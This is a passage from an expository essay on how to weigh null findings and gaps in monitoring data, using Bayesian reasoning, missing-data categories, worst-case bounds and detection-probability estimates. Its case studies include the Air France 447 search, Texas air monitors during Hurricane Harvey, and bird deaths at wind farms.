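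The result of a search is evidence even when the search could have detected only some incidents. Suppose that a prisoner faces a firing squad and every marksman misses. He could not have observed anything except his own survival, but it still gives him reason to think that they missed on purpose. Weisberg (2005), in *Firing squads and fine-tuning*, objects that Sober's treatment of selection rules out plainly correct inferences like this one, because it confuses what an observer should treat as background with what he should treat as evidence. For an investigator, the background includes what the search could detect and the places and dates it covered. An investigator who also takes the result as given before calculating its probability will conclude that every search is uninformative.

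Medical trials are a common source of weak null findings. Doctors often call a trial "negative" if it finds no statistically significant difference between two treatments. "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", a 1995 article by the statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland in the *British Medical Journal*, warned that many such trials are too small to detect a difference that matters. Suppose a drug doubles the rate of a side effect from 5% to 10%. A trial with 100 patients on the drug and 100 on a placebo has only about a 25% chance of finding a significant difference at the usual 5% threshold. If the probability that the drug has this effect was 50% before the trial, a null result lowers it to about 44%. The trial would need around 430 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

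Strevens defends the motto differently, by distinguishing a reason to believe something from objective evidence for it. Objective evidence requires likelihoods that are themselves objective, not just one person's estimate. On his reading, the motto means that absence of evidence is typically not *objective* evidence of absence. The same distinction applies to investigations. If a team has tested its search on known cases and found 80% of them, outsiders have good reason to accept that a null finding cuts the odds of harm to a fifth of what they were. If the team has guessed the 80%, its members can still use Bayes' theorem to revise their own beliefs, but outsiders have little reason to revise theirs in the same way.

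Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that probabilistic accounts don't fit sciences such as palaeogeology, where researchers use missing evidence even though they seldom expected to find any. Brewer argues that using it is justified there because it leads researchers to investigate related hypotheses. The objection doesn't refute the calculation, which only requires a find to be more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, even if a find is unlikely either way. But Brewer's argument does describe another use for a weak null finding, which is to prompt an investigator to ask whether the sensor worked or whether the harm would have left a trace.

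### Treating silence as a sign of harm

On 21 February 1942, Earl Warren, California's attorney general, testified at a congressional hearing about Japanese Americans. A questioner pointed out that they had not committed any sabotage. Warren replied that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it convinced him that they were waiting to strike together, as Japan had done at Pearl Harbor. The US government later interned Japanese Americans.

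In *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes the testimony from a book by the psychologist Robyn Dawes and uses likelihoods to explain the error. A secret network of saboteurs might hold back for a while, but if there are no saboteurs, there is certain to be no sabotage. An absence of sabotage is therefore more probable if there is no network.

This kind of reasoning is easy to test. The probability of harm before an observation is the average of its probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. So if finding nothing would raise the probability of harm, finding something would have to lower it. Warren would have had to accept an act of sabotage as evidence that Japanese Americans were loyal, and he seems unlikely to have done so.

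Some commenters on Yudkowsky's essay offer a better defence of Warren by distinguishing disorganised saboteurs, who would probably have acted already, from a disciplined network waiting for orders. Suppose the prior probabilities were 60% for no saboteurs, 30% for disorganised ones and 10% for a disciplined network, and the chances of seeing no sabotage by February were 100%, 20% and 90%. Seeing none would change the probabilities to 80%, 8% and 12%. A disciplined network would be slightly more likely than before, as Warren thought, but the probability that there were any saboteurs would have halved, from 40% to 20%.

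An investigator who says that a clean record "only shows how well they hide it" may be mistaken. A clean record is evidence for skilled concealment over clumsy wrongdoing, but it is stronger evidence for innocence. Missing information is evidence of harm only if it is more likely when harm has occurred than when it hasn't. This can be the case when a log that normally has an entry every minute goes blank, or when someone refuses access because they have something to hide.

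### The search for Air France Flight 447

Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Searchers took nearly two years to find the wreck, partly because they had already listened for it in the right place and heard nothing. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes the calculations that led to the wreck.

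The aircraft sent its last position at 02:10 and its last message about four minutes later. France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded that the wreck must be within 40 nautical miles of that position, an area of more than 17,000 square kilometres, according to its *Sea Search Operations* (2012). Searchers found the first floating debris on the sixth day, after currents had carried it a long way.

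Each of the two flight recorders had a beacon that emits pulses of sound underwater. From 10 June to 10 July, while the batteries were expected to last, ships towed US Navy listening devices along lines that covered the planned flight path. A French submarine also listened. None of them detected a beacon.

The BEA then rated how reliably each device had searched each part of the ocean, assuming that the beacons worked. In August it sent a ship to search a strip that the listening devices had not covered. The ship used sonar, which builds an image of the seabed from echoes and so doesn't need a beacon, but found nothing. In April and May 2010, sonar teams searched a rectangle that oceanographers had identified by calculating how bodies and debris had drifted. The oceanographers gave a 95% probability that the wreck was inside it. The teams found nothing there or in the areas they searched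 next.

The searchers also lost several days to a false positive. In May 2010 the French navy announced that the submarine's recordings contained signals like those of a beacon, and the BEA diverted its ship to search the area. The wreck turned out to be 40 nautical miles from there.

In July 2010 the BEA asked Stone's team at Metron, an American company, to work out where the wreck probably lay, given everything known about the crash and the failed searches. The team started with a weighted mixture of three probability maps. The first, weighted 35%, gave every point in the circle the same probability. The second, also weighted 35%, was based on nine earlier accidents in which pilots had lost control at cruising altitude, and gave higher probability to places close to the last known position. The third, weighted 30%, was based on tracing the drift of the bodies backwards.

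The team represented this mixture with 75,000 points, each a possible location of the wreck. For each failed search, it used Bayes' theorem to update the points' weights. It multiplied each weight by the probability that the search would have missed a wreck at that point, then rescaled the weights to add up to one.

For the acoustic search, the team estimated a 90% chance of detecting a working beacon within 1,730 metres of a ship's track, and an 80% chance that each beacon had survived the crash. The chance of detecting at least one was 92% if the beacons survived or failed independently, and 72% if they survived or failed together. Because the beacons might have been close together in the aircraft, the team gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher, for a detection probability of 77%. Since no beacon was heard, the probability of each point in the area fell to 23% of its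 previous value, before rescaling.

The team treated the first six days of the surface search more cautiously. Its model implied that aircraft should have seen debris sooner, so the team assumed a 70% chance that the search had been ineffective for some unknown reason. The failure to find debris could therefore cut the weight of a point by at most 30%.

The resulting map already allowed for some chance that the beacons had failed, but the team still doubted them, so it made a second map that assumed neither beacon had worked. This removed the acoustic search from the calculation, and the areas where the ships had listened regained the probability they had lost. The BEA published the study in January 2011 and planned a new search that would start from the centre of the circle and skip only the places that sonar had already covered.

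The search began on 25 March. On 2 April an underwater robot's sonar picked up a cluster of echoes, and the next day photographs showed an engine, part of a wing and landing gear. The wreck was 6.5 nautical miles from the last known position, at a depth of about 3,900 metres. It was in a high-probability area of the second map and well inside the area where the ships had listened.

The BEA later calculated that a towed listening device had passed about 2,350 metres from one of the beacons on 22 June 2009 and about 2,000 metres from it the next day. A working beacon has a range of 2,000 to 3,000 metres, so an operator could in theory have heard it. Nobody had recorded the raw sound, so investigators could not check it later for a faint signal.

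The BEA recovered only one of the beacons. Stone and colleagues report that it made no signal when testers connected it to a charged battery, and conclude that both beacons probably failed. The BEA reports that the beacon's signal was abnormal even with a new battery, but considers the examination inconclusive because it took place more than two years after the crash. Failed beacons are still the most likely explanation, but the listeners may have missed a weak signal.

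Stone and colleagues write that they should have calculated the probabilities of beacon failure and location together, instead of making two maps. A simplified version with their numbers shows that each search that finds nothing elsewhere is a reason to doubt the first search. Suppose that the wreck is equally likely to be inside or outside the area where the ships listened, that both beacons survive or fail together, with an 80% chance of survival, and that the ships have a 90% chance of hearing working beacons inside the area. After the ships hear nothing, the probability that the wreck is inside falls from 50% to 22%. If sonar with a 90% chance of detecting the wreck then searches everywhere outside the area and finds nothing, the probability that the wreck is inside rises to 74%, and the probability that the beacons failed rises from 20% at the start to 58%.

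The statistician Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, points out that the wreck would not have been found if the team had treated the area as already searched and ruled it out. He credits the team's judgement more than Bayes' theorem, which accounts only for the uncertainties that someone chooses to include. He also questions how much of the earlier failure was due to method, since the earlier searchers may have had different information and beliefs. Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, agrees that the method needs careful use but argues that no other framework could have combined so many subjective judgements. Both views are consistent with what happened. The team could use the theorem to work out how much weight to give the beacons' silence, but only if someone first asked whether the beacons worked.

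### How to word a null finding

Suppose that a company wants to know whether intruders copied its customer files. It could report its null finding in at least three ways.

A company can truthfully say "We found no evidence that anyone copied the files" whether it searched thoroughly, searched one server out of fifty, or didn't search at all. Stephens distinguishes between having no evidence that something happened and having evidence that it didn't. The company's statement means only that it has no evidence of copying, but many readers will take it as reassurance.

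"We searched the download logs of all fifty servers from March to June, and had about an 80% chance of finding a copy if there was one" is much more useful than "we found nothing". It shows readers what was searched, so they can see that February and paper files were not covered. They can also update their own estimates. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of theft before the search should now think 17%, and someone who thought 10% should now think 2%. The company should also explain how it arrived at the 80%, since a figure from a test on planted downloads deserves more trust than a guess. If it can't give a figure, it can give a range, or at least list the kinds of copying that the search would have missed.

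The probability of detection should also refer to a specific kind of event. A search of download logs might catch nearly every bulk download but never catch an employee who photographed the screen, and a single figure for "data theft" would hide that difference.

"Nobody copied the files" is a claim about what happened, so it needs much stronger support than "the search found nothing." Suppose the probability of theft was 50% before the search, and the search gives no false alarms. Finding nothing would lower that probability below 5% only if the search had about a 95% chance of detecting a theft, and below 1% only if it had about a 99% chance. The required chance is lower if theft was less likely to begin with, but few searches of incomplete records are reliable enough, so investigators should seldom write "nobody copied the files" without other evidence.

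Even a specific statement can be wrong if it rests on a mistake about what the search covered. In autumn 2023, hackers broke into the customer support system of Okta, which manages log-ins for other businesses. Okta first reported that the hackers had obtained files belonging to 134 customers, fewer than 1% of its total. At the end of November, it disclosed that they had also downloaded a report with the names and email addresses of nearly everyone who used the support system.

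Okta's investigators had recreated that report during their first review, but they had left its filters on. The hackers had run it without filters and taken a much longer list. The investigators discovered the error when they saw that the file size in the download log was larger than their copy's. The contact details were less sensitive than some of the stolen files, but they could help criminals write convincing phishing emails, and most of the people affected had gone weeks without a warning. If Okta had compared the file sizes during the first review, it could have found the mistake before publishing a count.

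## When the gaps depend on the harm

The estimates so far are based on the assumption that harm is about as common while a monitor is off as while it is on. That assumption fails when the harm, or something that comes with it, causes the gap.

### Three kinds of missing data

The statistician Donald Rubin published the standard classification of missing data in 1976, which has three categories. If data are missing by pure chance, simple scaling works. If they are missing for reasons the investigator has recorded, the investigator has to allow for those reasons when scaling up. If they are missing for reasons tied to the unseen value itself, neither method works.

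Suppose a factory spills waste on 20 out of 100 days, and a camera works on only 60 of the 100. If the camera fails at random, it will record spills on about 12 of those 60 days. That is one day in five, which over 100 days gives the correct total of 20.

Now suppose that the factory has 50 busy days with 15 spills and 50 quiet days with five, and that steam fogs the camera's lens on 40 of the busy days. The camera records all five spills on quiet days, but only about three in the ten busy days when it works. Scaling up eight spills in 60 days gives about 13 in 100, which is too low. But the factory's production log shows which days were busy, so the investigator can scale each group separately. Three spills in ten busy days imply 15 in 50, and adding the five on quiet days gives 20 again. Statisticians call such data "missing at random". The name is confusing, because it only means that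 among days with the same recorded features, the gaps are unrelated to the spills.

Finally, suppose a worker switches the camera off whenever he sees a spill coming, and so hides 15 of the 20 spills. The camera records the other five in 60 days, which scales up to about eight for the whole period. Such data are called "missing not at random", and separating busy days from quiet ones doesn't correct the estimate, because in both groups the missing days have more spills per day than the recorded ones.

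The steam and the worker both create informative gaps, which are gaps that are more or less likely when harm is taking place. Such gaps can also make harm look too common. If a police officer turns on her body camera only when an encounter becomes hostile, her footage will make the public seem more hostile than it is.

An investigator can often show that gaps are not due to pure chance, for example because most of them fall on busy days. But the recorded data cannot rule out gaps that depend on the unseen values. Suppose a monitor ran on 60 days out of 100 and recorded harm on 3 of them. Harm may have occurred on 2 of the other 40 days, or on 30. The records would be identical, so no statistical test of them can distinguish the two cases. Distinguishing them requires evidence from outside the monitor, such as a satellite image or a neighbour's readings.

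### When the event shuts down the monitor

Hurricane Harvey reached the Texas coast on 25 August 2017. The Houston area has hundreds of petrochemical plants, which release much more pollution than usual when they shut down in a hurry, break down or restart. On 23 August, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which runs the state's air monitors, began preparing to shut down its Houston network to protect it from the storm. *EPA Needs to Improve Its Emergency Planning* (2019), an audit by the US Environmental Protection Agency's Office of Inspector General, found that most releases of toxic air pollutants happened within five days of landfall, before mobile monitoring could measure them.

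The storm therefore caused both the pollution and the gap. A single decision can also cause both harm and a gap in monitoring, as when a company tests an AI system's dangerous abilities with its usual safeguards off.

The commission could have left the monitors running. Louisiana and New Jersey keep theirs on in bad weather, according to KPRC 2's *Texas’ air quality monitors were offline during critical periods* (2021). But a flood that wrecked the equipment would also have left the commission without readings in the following weeks, so the shutdown isn't in itself a sign of bad faith.

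The length of the gap is disputed. The auditors wrote that most of the network was working again by 13 September. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (2020) put the date at 2 September in a letter to the inspector general, and accused the auditors of considering only five of the 33 instruments in the area that could detect toxic pollutants. It added that four privately owned ones had run throughout the storm. If so, Courthouse News was wrong to report that more than half of the known emissions occurred when there were no air monitors, although four fixed instruments can measure only the air that reaches them.

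Companies' own reports didn't fill the gap, because Texas suspended its reporting rule during the hurricane and for seven months afterwards. Only 13 of nearly 400 major facilities in two counties reported extra emissions from shutting down or starting up. Voluntary reports from those counties added up to 340 tons of toxic pollutants, 282 of them from a single gasoline spill. Scaling up from 13 facilities to 400 would be a mistake, because facilities chose whether to report, and those that didn't may have had little to report or a lot.

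An investigator knows exactly when the storm occurred, but she can scale stormy days separately, like the busy days at the factory, only if she has enough readings from them. Texas has few such readings. During a winter storm in February 2021, the state's air samples fell from nearly 16,000 a day to fewer than 1,000, while reports of breakdowns and emergency shutdowns at plants rose sharply, according to The Texas Tribune's *State report shows how Texas environmental agency misses industrial pollution spikes* (2022).

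The state report acknowledged that it lacked data "at a time when emissions may be the greatest". It also found few health risks in the weeks after storms, and the commission concluded that it could often stop monitoring sooner. That may be reasonable for those later weeks, but the finding doesn't cover the first days. The report argued that hurricane winds quickly disperse pollution during those days, but the Texas Tribune pointed out that the report had no data on whether the winds were strong when the plants were releasing pollution.

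### When the monitored party knows the schedule

In the United States, many sites measure particulate matter (fine dust and soot) on only one day in six. Staff have to collect filters and analyse them in a laboratory, so daily monitoring costs about twice as much. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the monitoring calendar before each year begins, so local governments and factories can keep the air cleaner on monitored days.

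In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) tested whether pollution differs on days when ground monitors are off, using a NASA satellite that measures every morning how much sunlight the particles in the air block. Zou compared readings around 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013. Over the six-day monitoring cycle, pollution was steady on the five unmonitored days and about 1.6% lower on the monitored one. The drop is about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends, but the working week can't explain it, because the monitored day falls on each day of the week in turn.

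Zou also checked places where nobody had a reason to create a gap, and found none around sites that measured pollution every day or sites that followed the six-day calendar for pollutants with no legal limit. At 490 sites that closed during the period, a gap of about 2.1% disappeared after the closure because the air became dirtier on the days when the monitor would have run. The sites had apparently been recording unusually clean days.

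If pollution at ground level differs by the same percentage as in the satellite data, the monitors understate the true average by only about 1.3%. But the gap exceeded 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and it was close to zero when the air had been clean. With a 7% gap, a recorded average of 14.5 would mean a true average of about 15.3. The error is therefore largest where it is most likely to change whether a county appears to meet the limit.

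It is less clear who was responsible. The EPA penalises whole counties, so local governments have a motive, and they also see the monitoring results. On monitored days, cities were about 10% more likely to issue a pollution warning, which asks residents to drive less. That increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings Zou studied. The evidence about factories is indirect. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which often run below capacity and can move production between days.

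The EPA draws up its one-day-in-six calendar without regard to pollution, but the missing days stopped being as good as random once people adapted to the schedule. Checking only how the agency chose the dates would not have revealed this. Unannounced dates would make adapting harder, although Zou notes that filters need so much fieldwork that local staff would have to know the dates in advance. More frequent monitoring also seems to help. At sites that measured pollution one day in three, the pollution gap was less than 0.3% and could have been due to chance.

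### When the keeper switches the monitor off

On 9 September 2013, officials closed two of the three lanes leading from Fort Lee, New Jersey, to the George Washington Bridge. They did it for political revenge, under the pretext of a traffic study, and caused huge traffic jams for days. A state air monitor on a firehouse roof in nearby Jersey City recorded nothing from 6 to 18 September, its longest gap since installation. The EPA investigated and blamed an equipment fault.

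One gap can easily be a coincidence, and this one began three days before the lanes closed, so Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) looked for a pattern over several years in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*. (This Rubin is the economist Edward Rubin, not the statistician.) States run their own monitors, and each monitor is usually allowed to miss up to a quarter of its scheduled readings. When the EPA checks whether a county meets the limits, it ignores the missing days. States also issue public alerts before days when they forecast high pollution, so the alerts show when local officials expected high readings.

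The firehouse monitor normally produced data on 88% of days. Across 21 alerts between 2007 and 2014, that share fell by about 29 percentage points on the day of the alert and the day before. To see how often chance would produce such a pattern, the researchers assigned the alerts to random dates 5,000 times. Only 1.4% of those random assignments gave a change as large as the real one in the week around an alert.

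They then repeated the test on 1,359 monitors that were supposed to run every day. About 12% had a statistically significant change in data around alerts. Chance would produce about 5%, so it may explain many of these cases. But chance should produce as many increases in data as decreases, and the excess consisted of decreases. The suspicious monitors also clustered in 14 metropolitan areas and were more common in counties that had broken the federal limits.

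The researchers used readings from monitors within 20 miles to estimate what the fine-particle monitors on the list would have recorded on the missing days. The missing days included more very polluted ones than the recorded days did. At the other monitors, missing and recorded days looked alike. Detecting gaps that depend on the unrecorded value requires outside evidence like these nearby readings.

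When Mu and colleagues presented their results to EPA officials, the officials suggested that local agencies may have been servicing the monitors to prepare them for the coming pollution. In that case nobody cheated, but the records would still understate pollution because the monitors would be off on the worst days. An investigator who only wants to know how dirty the air was doesn't need to determine the agencies' motive.

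Whoever runs a monitor can also distort its readings without leaving any gap. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) examines private firms that run air-monitoring stations in Chinese cities. It finds that after a city gave other contracts to the firm that monitored it, reported fine-particle pollution fell by 6%, while satellite measurements did not change. A complete record from an interested party therefore needs as much checking as one with gaps.

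### Refused access and destroyed records

Like other missing information, a refusal counts against a party only to the extent that parties with harm to hide are more likely to refuse than parties without. Investigators are often tempted to go further and treat a refusal as a confession.

Suppose that 20 of 100 companies have harm to hide, and that 60% of those, or 12 companies, refuse to admit inspectors. If only 5% of the other 80 refuse, 12 of the 16 companies that refuse are hiding harm, so a company that refuses has a 75% chance of hiding harm. If 30% of the other 80 refuse, the chance is 33%. If 60% of them refuse, because every company's lawyers give the same advice, the chance is 20%, the same as for any company, so a refusal is not evidence of harm.

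There are many innocent reasons to refuse. A hospital may be protecting its patients' privacy, and a manufacturer its trade secrets. A state that has just been bombed may fear that inspectors' reports will help its enemies choose their next targets. Some organisations don't have the staff to answer questions.

The two sides in the Harvey audit disagreed about whether the Texas commission had refused to cooperate. The EPA Office of Inspector General reported that the commission cancelled a meeting because of an approaching storm, declined to meet during a later visit and never answered its written questions. The commission's chairman replied that both sides had scheduling problems, and that the auditors had lost patience and abandoned agreed meetings. He also pointed out that much of the monitoring data was already on a public website. Even if the auditors' account is right, the refusal is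 therefore poor evidence that the air was dangerous. It would be better evidence that officials did not want to defend their decision to shut down the monitors.

An investigator can make a refusal more informative by removing the innocent reasons for it. She can offer to change the date, accept records without patients' names, or let an independent expert inspect the secret process. If the company still refuses, that is stronger evidence that it has something to hide.

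US courts face a similar problem when a party to a lawsuit loses electronic records. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, as amended in 2015, applies when a party should have kept the records for the lawsuit, lost them because it failed to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to repair that harm. The judge may presume that the records were unfavourable to the party that lost them (an adverse inference), or tell the jury that it may or must do so, only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of their use.

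Some courts had previously allowed an adverse inference when a party was merely negligent. The committee that drafted the 2015 amendment rejected this because information lost through negligence could have helped either side. The likelihood ratio supports this reasoning, because a careless company is about as likely to lose good records as bad ones, which makes the loss weak evidence of what the records contained. Deliberate destruction is stronger evidence that the records were damaging, since a company that destroys records on purpose usually has some idea of what they contain.

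An investigator doesn't have to follow the court's all-or-nothing test. If a company's system deletes every log after 90 days, the missing logs are not evidence of harm. If someone deleted only the logs from the week of an accident, that is some evidence against the company, even if nobody can prove intent. The investigator should also consider what else the logs might have contained, because an employee may have deleted them to hide an affair or an unrelated mistake.

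Regulators can avoid arguing about motives by deciding in advance how to penalise gaps. The EPA's Acid Rain Program does this for power plants, which must measure their emissions continuously. Mu and colleagues describe its rule for sulphur dioxide. If a plant records fewer than 90% of hours, the agency fills each missing hour with the highest value from the previous 720 hours. This will usually overstate emissions, so a plant gains little by switching off its monitor. The rule is good for discouraging gaps, but an investigator who wants an accurate total should not treat the substituted values as measurements.

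### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski argues that researchers should first work out what they can conclude from the data without assuming anything about the missing part. The monitor described earlier ran on 60% of days and recorded harm on 5% of those, so monitored days with harm make up 0.60 × 5%, or 3%, of all days. The true share of days with harm is therefore between 3%, if there was no harm on the other 40% of days, and 43%, if there was harm on all of them.

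More generally, if a monitor runs on a share m of days and records harm on a share p of those, the true share of days with harm lies between:

m × p and m × p + (1 − m)

The distance between these bounds is 1 − m, the share of days without monitoring. Ten more years of data from a monitor that runs on 60% of days would narrow the usual margin of error around the 5% but not the distance between the bounds, which could make the 5% look much more reliable than it is. The bounds assume that the monitor is right about the days it covers. If it misses harm on some of those days, the true share could be above 43%.

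Such bounds can be too wide to use. A regulator can't do much with "between 3% and 43%", and the upper figure is right only if harm occurred on every unmonitored day, which few people would believe. For quantities with no natural maximum, such as tons of pollution, there is no upper bound.

Manski replies that a narrower answer requires an assumption, so researchers should state the assumption and let others dispute it. Stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, a trade-off he calls the "law of decreasing credibility." The table gives the results of several assumptions for the same monitor.

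| Assumption about the unmonitored days | Share of all days with harm |
|---|---|
| None | 3% to 43% |
| Harm was at least as common as on monitored days | 5% to 43% |
| Harm was at least as common, but no more than three times as common | 5% to 9% |
| Harm was exactly as common | 5% |

Simple scaling gives the 5% in the last row. An investigator who reports only that figure has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the gaps were uninformative. The second row is a sensible starting point for a monitor that tended to be off around pollution alerts. Using the third row requires a reason for choosing three instead of two or ten. Zou's satellite comparison provides this kind of evidence for average pollution, but a small difference in the average could still mean a large difference in how many days exceed a limit.

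Outside evidence can replace some of the assumptions. Suppose a neighbour's monitor covered 20 of the 40 missing days in every 100 and recorded harm on two of them. Harm then occurred on at least five and at most 25 days in every 100. This range requires no assumption about how the 20 days still missing compare with the others.

Even wide bounds can settle some questions. If the law allows harm on no more than 2% of days, the factory broke it even in the best case. If the limit is 10%, the bounds don't settle whether the factory broke the law, but they narrow the question to whether harm occurred on more than 17.5% of the unmonitored days, three and a half times the recorded rate. That may be hard to believe if lightning disabled the monitor, but much easier to believe if the factory's manager controlled the switch.

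## Estimating the total when the detection probability is known

An investigator who knows the detection probability can estimate the total number of events by dividing the number of findings by that probability, so she doesn't need worst-case bounds. In the first worked example, ten findings and a detection probability of about 25% gave an estimate of forty events.

That estimate has a margin of error even if the 25% is exactly right. Suppose that forty events occur and each independently has a 25% chance of becoming a finding. The investigator will get between seven and thirteen findings about four times in five, so her estimate will usually fall between 28 and 52. If M events occur and the detection probability is g, the typical error (the standard deviation) of the estimate is:

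√(M × (1 − g) ÷ g)

If each event independently has a 25% chance of being detected, the investigator can estimate the total by dividing the number of events found by 0.25. The standard error of this estimate is about 11 when there are forty events. When there are four, it is about 3.5, nearly as large as the total. With four events, the investigator has a 32% chance of finding none and estimating zero, a 42% chance of finding one and correctly estimating four, and a 26% chance of finding at least two and estimating eight or more.

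Errors in the detection probability matter most when it is low. Ten findings imply 200 events if the detection probability is 5%, but 333 if it is really 3% and 143 if it is really 7%. An error of two percentage points adds 133 events in one direction but removes only 57 in the other, so uncertainty about a low detection probability tends to push the estimate up. *Evidence of Absence (v2.0) Software User Guide* (Dalthorp, Huso and Dail, 2017) recommends dividing findings by the detection probability only as a rough "reality check". It warns that this method can be strongly biased when the detection probability is small, gives inaccurate confidence intervals when there are few findings, and "collapses entirely" when there are none.

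### Events with different detection probabilities

In 1952 the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published an estimator for surveys in which some people are more likely than others to enter the sample. It also works for incidents. Each finding counts as one divided by its own detection probability, and the investigator adds up the results:

Estimated total = 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₓ

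Here x is the number of findings and p₁ is the probability of detecting the first one. The earlier example had seven severe findings, each with a 70% chance of detection, and three mild ones, each with a 10% chance. Each severe finding stands for 1.43 events and each mild one for ten, so the estimate is ten severe events and thirty mild ones, which is the correct mix.

The estimate is still imprecise, with a typical error of about 17 events. Nearly all of that error comes from the three mild findings, because one more or one fewer would change the total by ten. The estimator also can't account for events that had no chance of detection. If a company's monitoring never covers its contractors' laptops, the estimate will omit any events on them.

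### The limit after a null finding

With no findings there is nothing to add up, but the investigator can still ask how many events could plausibly have escaped. If each event is found with probability g, one event escapes with probability 1 − g, and m independent events all escape with probability:

(1 − g)ᵐ

Suppose the detection probability g is 0.3. The chance of missing every event is 5.8% if there were eight and 4.0% if there were nine. At the usual 95% confidence level, an investigator rejects any total that would go completely undetected less than 5% of the time, so finding no events is compatible with a total of up to eight.

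| Detection probability | Most events compatible with finding none (95% level) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 58 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 30% | 8 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 90% | 1 |
| 99% | 0 |

When the detection probability g is small, the limit is roughly 3 ÷ g. The limit doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that eight or fewer events occurred, because that probability also depends on how likely harm was before the search. The same method works when there are a few findings. With g = 0.3 and one finding, the simple estimate is about three events, but the result is compatible with up to thirteen.

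The limit depends heavily on the assumption that events escape detection independently of one another. If there is a 30% chance that the sensor was off throughout, the chance of detecting nothing is at least 30% however many events occurred, so the investigator can't set any limit at the 95% level until she checks the sensor.

### The rule of three

Even when investigators have examined every case fully and found no harm, they may want to know how high the underlying risk could be. Suppose a hospital has performed a new operation 300 times without a death, and the next patient wants to know her own risk.

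If the risk of death is r, then n patients all survive with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The upper limit at the 95% level is the r that makes this equal to 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small r the logarithm of 1 − r is close to −r, so n × r is about 3 and the limit is:

r = 3 ÷ n

For 300 operations the limit is 1%. Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised this "rule of three" in 1983 in the medical article "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?". Eypasch and colleagues reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), during the boom in keyhole surgery, when some surgeons were claiming that none of their patients had died. Their paper recommends the rule for more than 30 cases. With 20 cases the rule gives 15%, while the exact limit is 13.9%.

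The rule assumes that cases are independent, that the next cases will resemble the past ones, and that examiners would have noticed any harm. Examiners are more likely to miss an infection that develops at home than a death on the operating table. If they notice a share d of harms, the limit for n cases becomes 3 ÷ (n × d). For a thousand cases, it is 0.3% if they notice every harm and 1.2% if they notice a quarter of them.

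It also assumes that nobody chose the cases because they went well. Suppose that 100 surgeons each perform 100 operations, each with a 1% risk of death. About 37 of the surgeons will have no deaths. If only those 37 publish, a reader who pools their 3,700 operations will calculate an upper limit of 0.08%, less than a tenth of the true risk.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several upper limits compounds their pessimism. If ten hospitals each report 100 operations without a death, the upper limit for each is 3%. A health ministry that applies 3% to all of them will plan for 30 deaths in the next thousand operations, although the combined record of a thousand operations without a death gives an upper limit of three deaths.

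*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* raises a broader objection, that people should use all the available information about a risk and consider the whole range of possible values, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". If a new operation has had no deaths in 50 patients, the upper limit on its death rate is 6%. A hospital that compared this limit with an established operation's known death rate of 2% would reject the new operation merely because surgeons had not performed it often. The upper limit shows how much harm is consistent with the data, but it is a poor estimate of the actual risk.

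### Bird and bat deaths at wind farms

Wind-farm biologists have worked out these methods in unusual detail. Turbines kill birds and bats, and permits often cap how many protected animals a wind farm may kill, but searchers find few of the bodies.

A body is found only if it lands on searched ground, remains there until a search, and is noticed. Bodies fall more densely near the turbine, so a search of the inner half of a plot may cover far more than half of them. Biologists estimate the share of bodies that land on searched ground from the distances at which bodies have been found, or from a physical model of how they fall.

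Monitoring staff plant carcasses to measure the other two probabilities, which are that searchers find a carcass that is present and that a carcass lasts until the search. In a searcher-efficiency trial, someone other than the searchers puts carcasses out before a routine search and counts how many the searchers find. In a persistence trial, staff put out fresh carcasses and return over several weeks to see how long each lasts before it decays or a scavenger takes it.

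Huso, Dalthorp and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating wind-turbine-caused bird and bat fatality when zero carcasses are observed*, applied the method to Foote Creek Rim, a wind farm in Wyoming where a year of scheduled searches found no dead raptors. Searchers had visited half the turbines, and the plots around those would have contained about 80% of the bodies, so the searches covered 40% of all deaths. In earlier trials searchers had found 135 of 146 large birds, or 92%. The searches were 28 days apart, and only 57% of planted carcasses lasted that long. But a bird that dies midway between searches has to last only 14 days, and the researchers estimated that 90% would still be there at the next search. Multiplying the three probabilities gives:

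0.40 × 0.92 × 0.90 = 0.33

The researchers' fuller model gave 0.335. By the formula for null findings, finding no dead raptors is compatible with up to seven deaths. The trials took place in 1999 and 2000 and the searches in 2001 and 2002, so this result also assumes that searchers and scavengers performed much as they had in the trials.

Searchers sometimes get another chance to find a body they missed, but they are less likely to find it because the remaining bodies are older and harder to see. Suppose that searchers find 60% of new bodies and 30% of those they missed the first time, and that none disappear between searches. Two searches then find 72% of the bodies. Assuming that the second search works as well as the first would give 84%, which would make the estimate of deaths too low. The same error can occur when a second reviewer reads a company's records after the first has picked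 out the obvious incidents.

The US Geological Survey's free Evidence of Absence software combines these probabilities and their uncertainty. For each possible number of deaths, it calculates how likely the searches were to produce the observed count, then uses Bayes' theorem to give that number a probability. The user chooses a level, such as 80%, and gets an upper limit with about an 80% probability that the true number is no higher. With a prior in which every total is equally likely, finding nothing with a detection probability of 0.3 gives a 95% limit of eight deaths, as before, and an 80% limit of four. Huso and colleagues found that the choice of prior clearly affected the limit when the detection probability was below about 0.15, but made little difference above about 0.45.

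### The bats of Oahu

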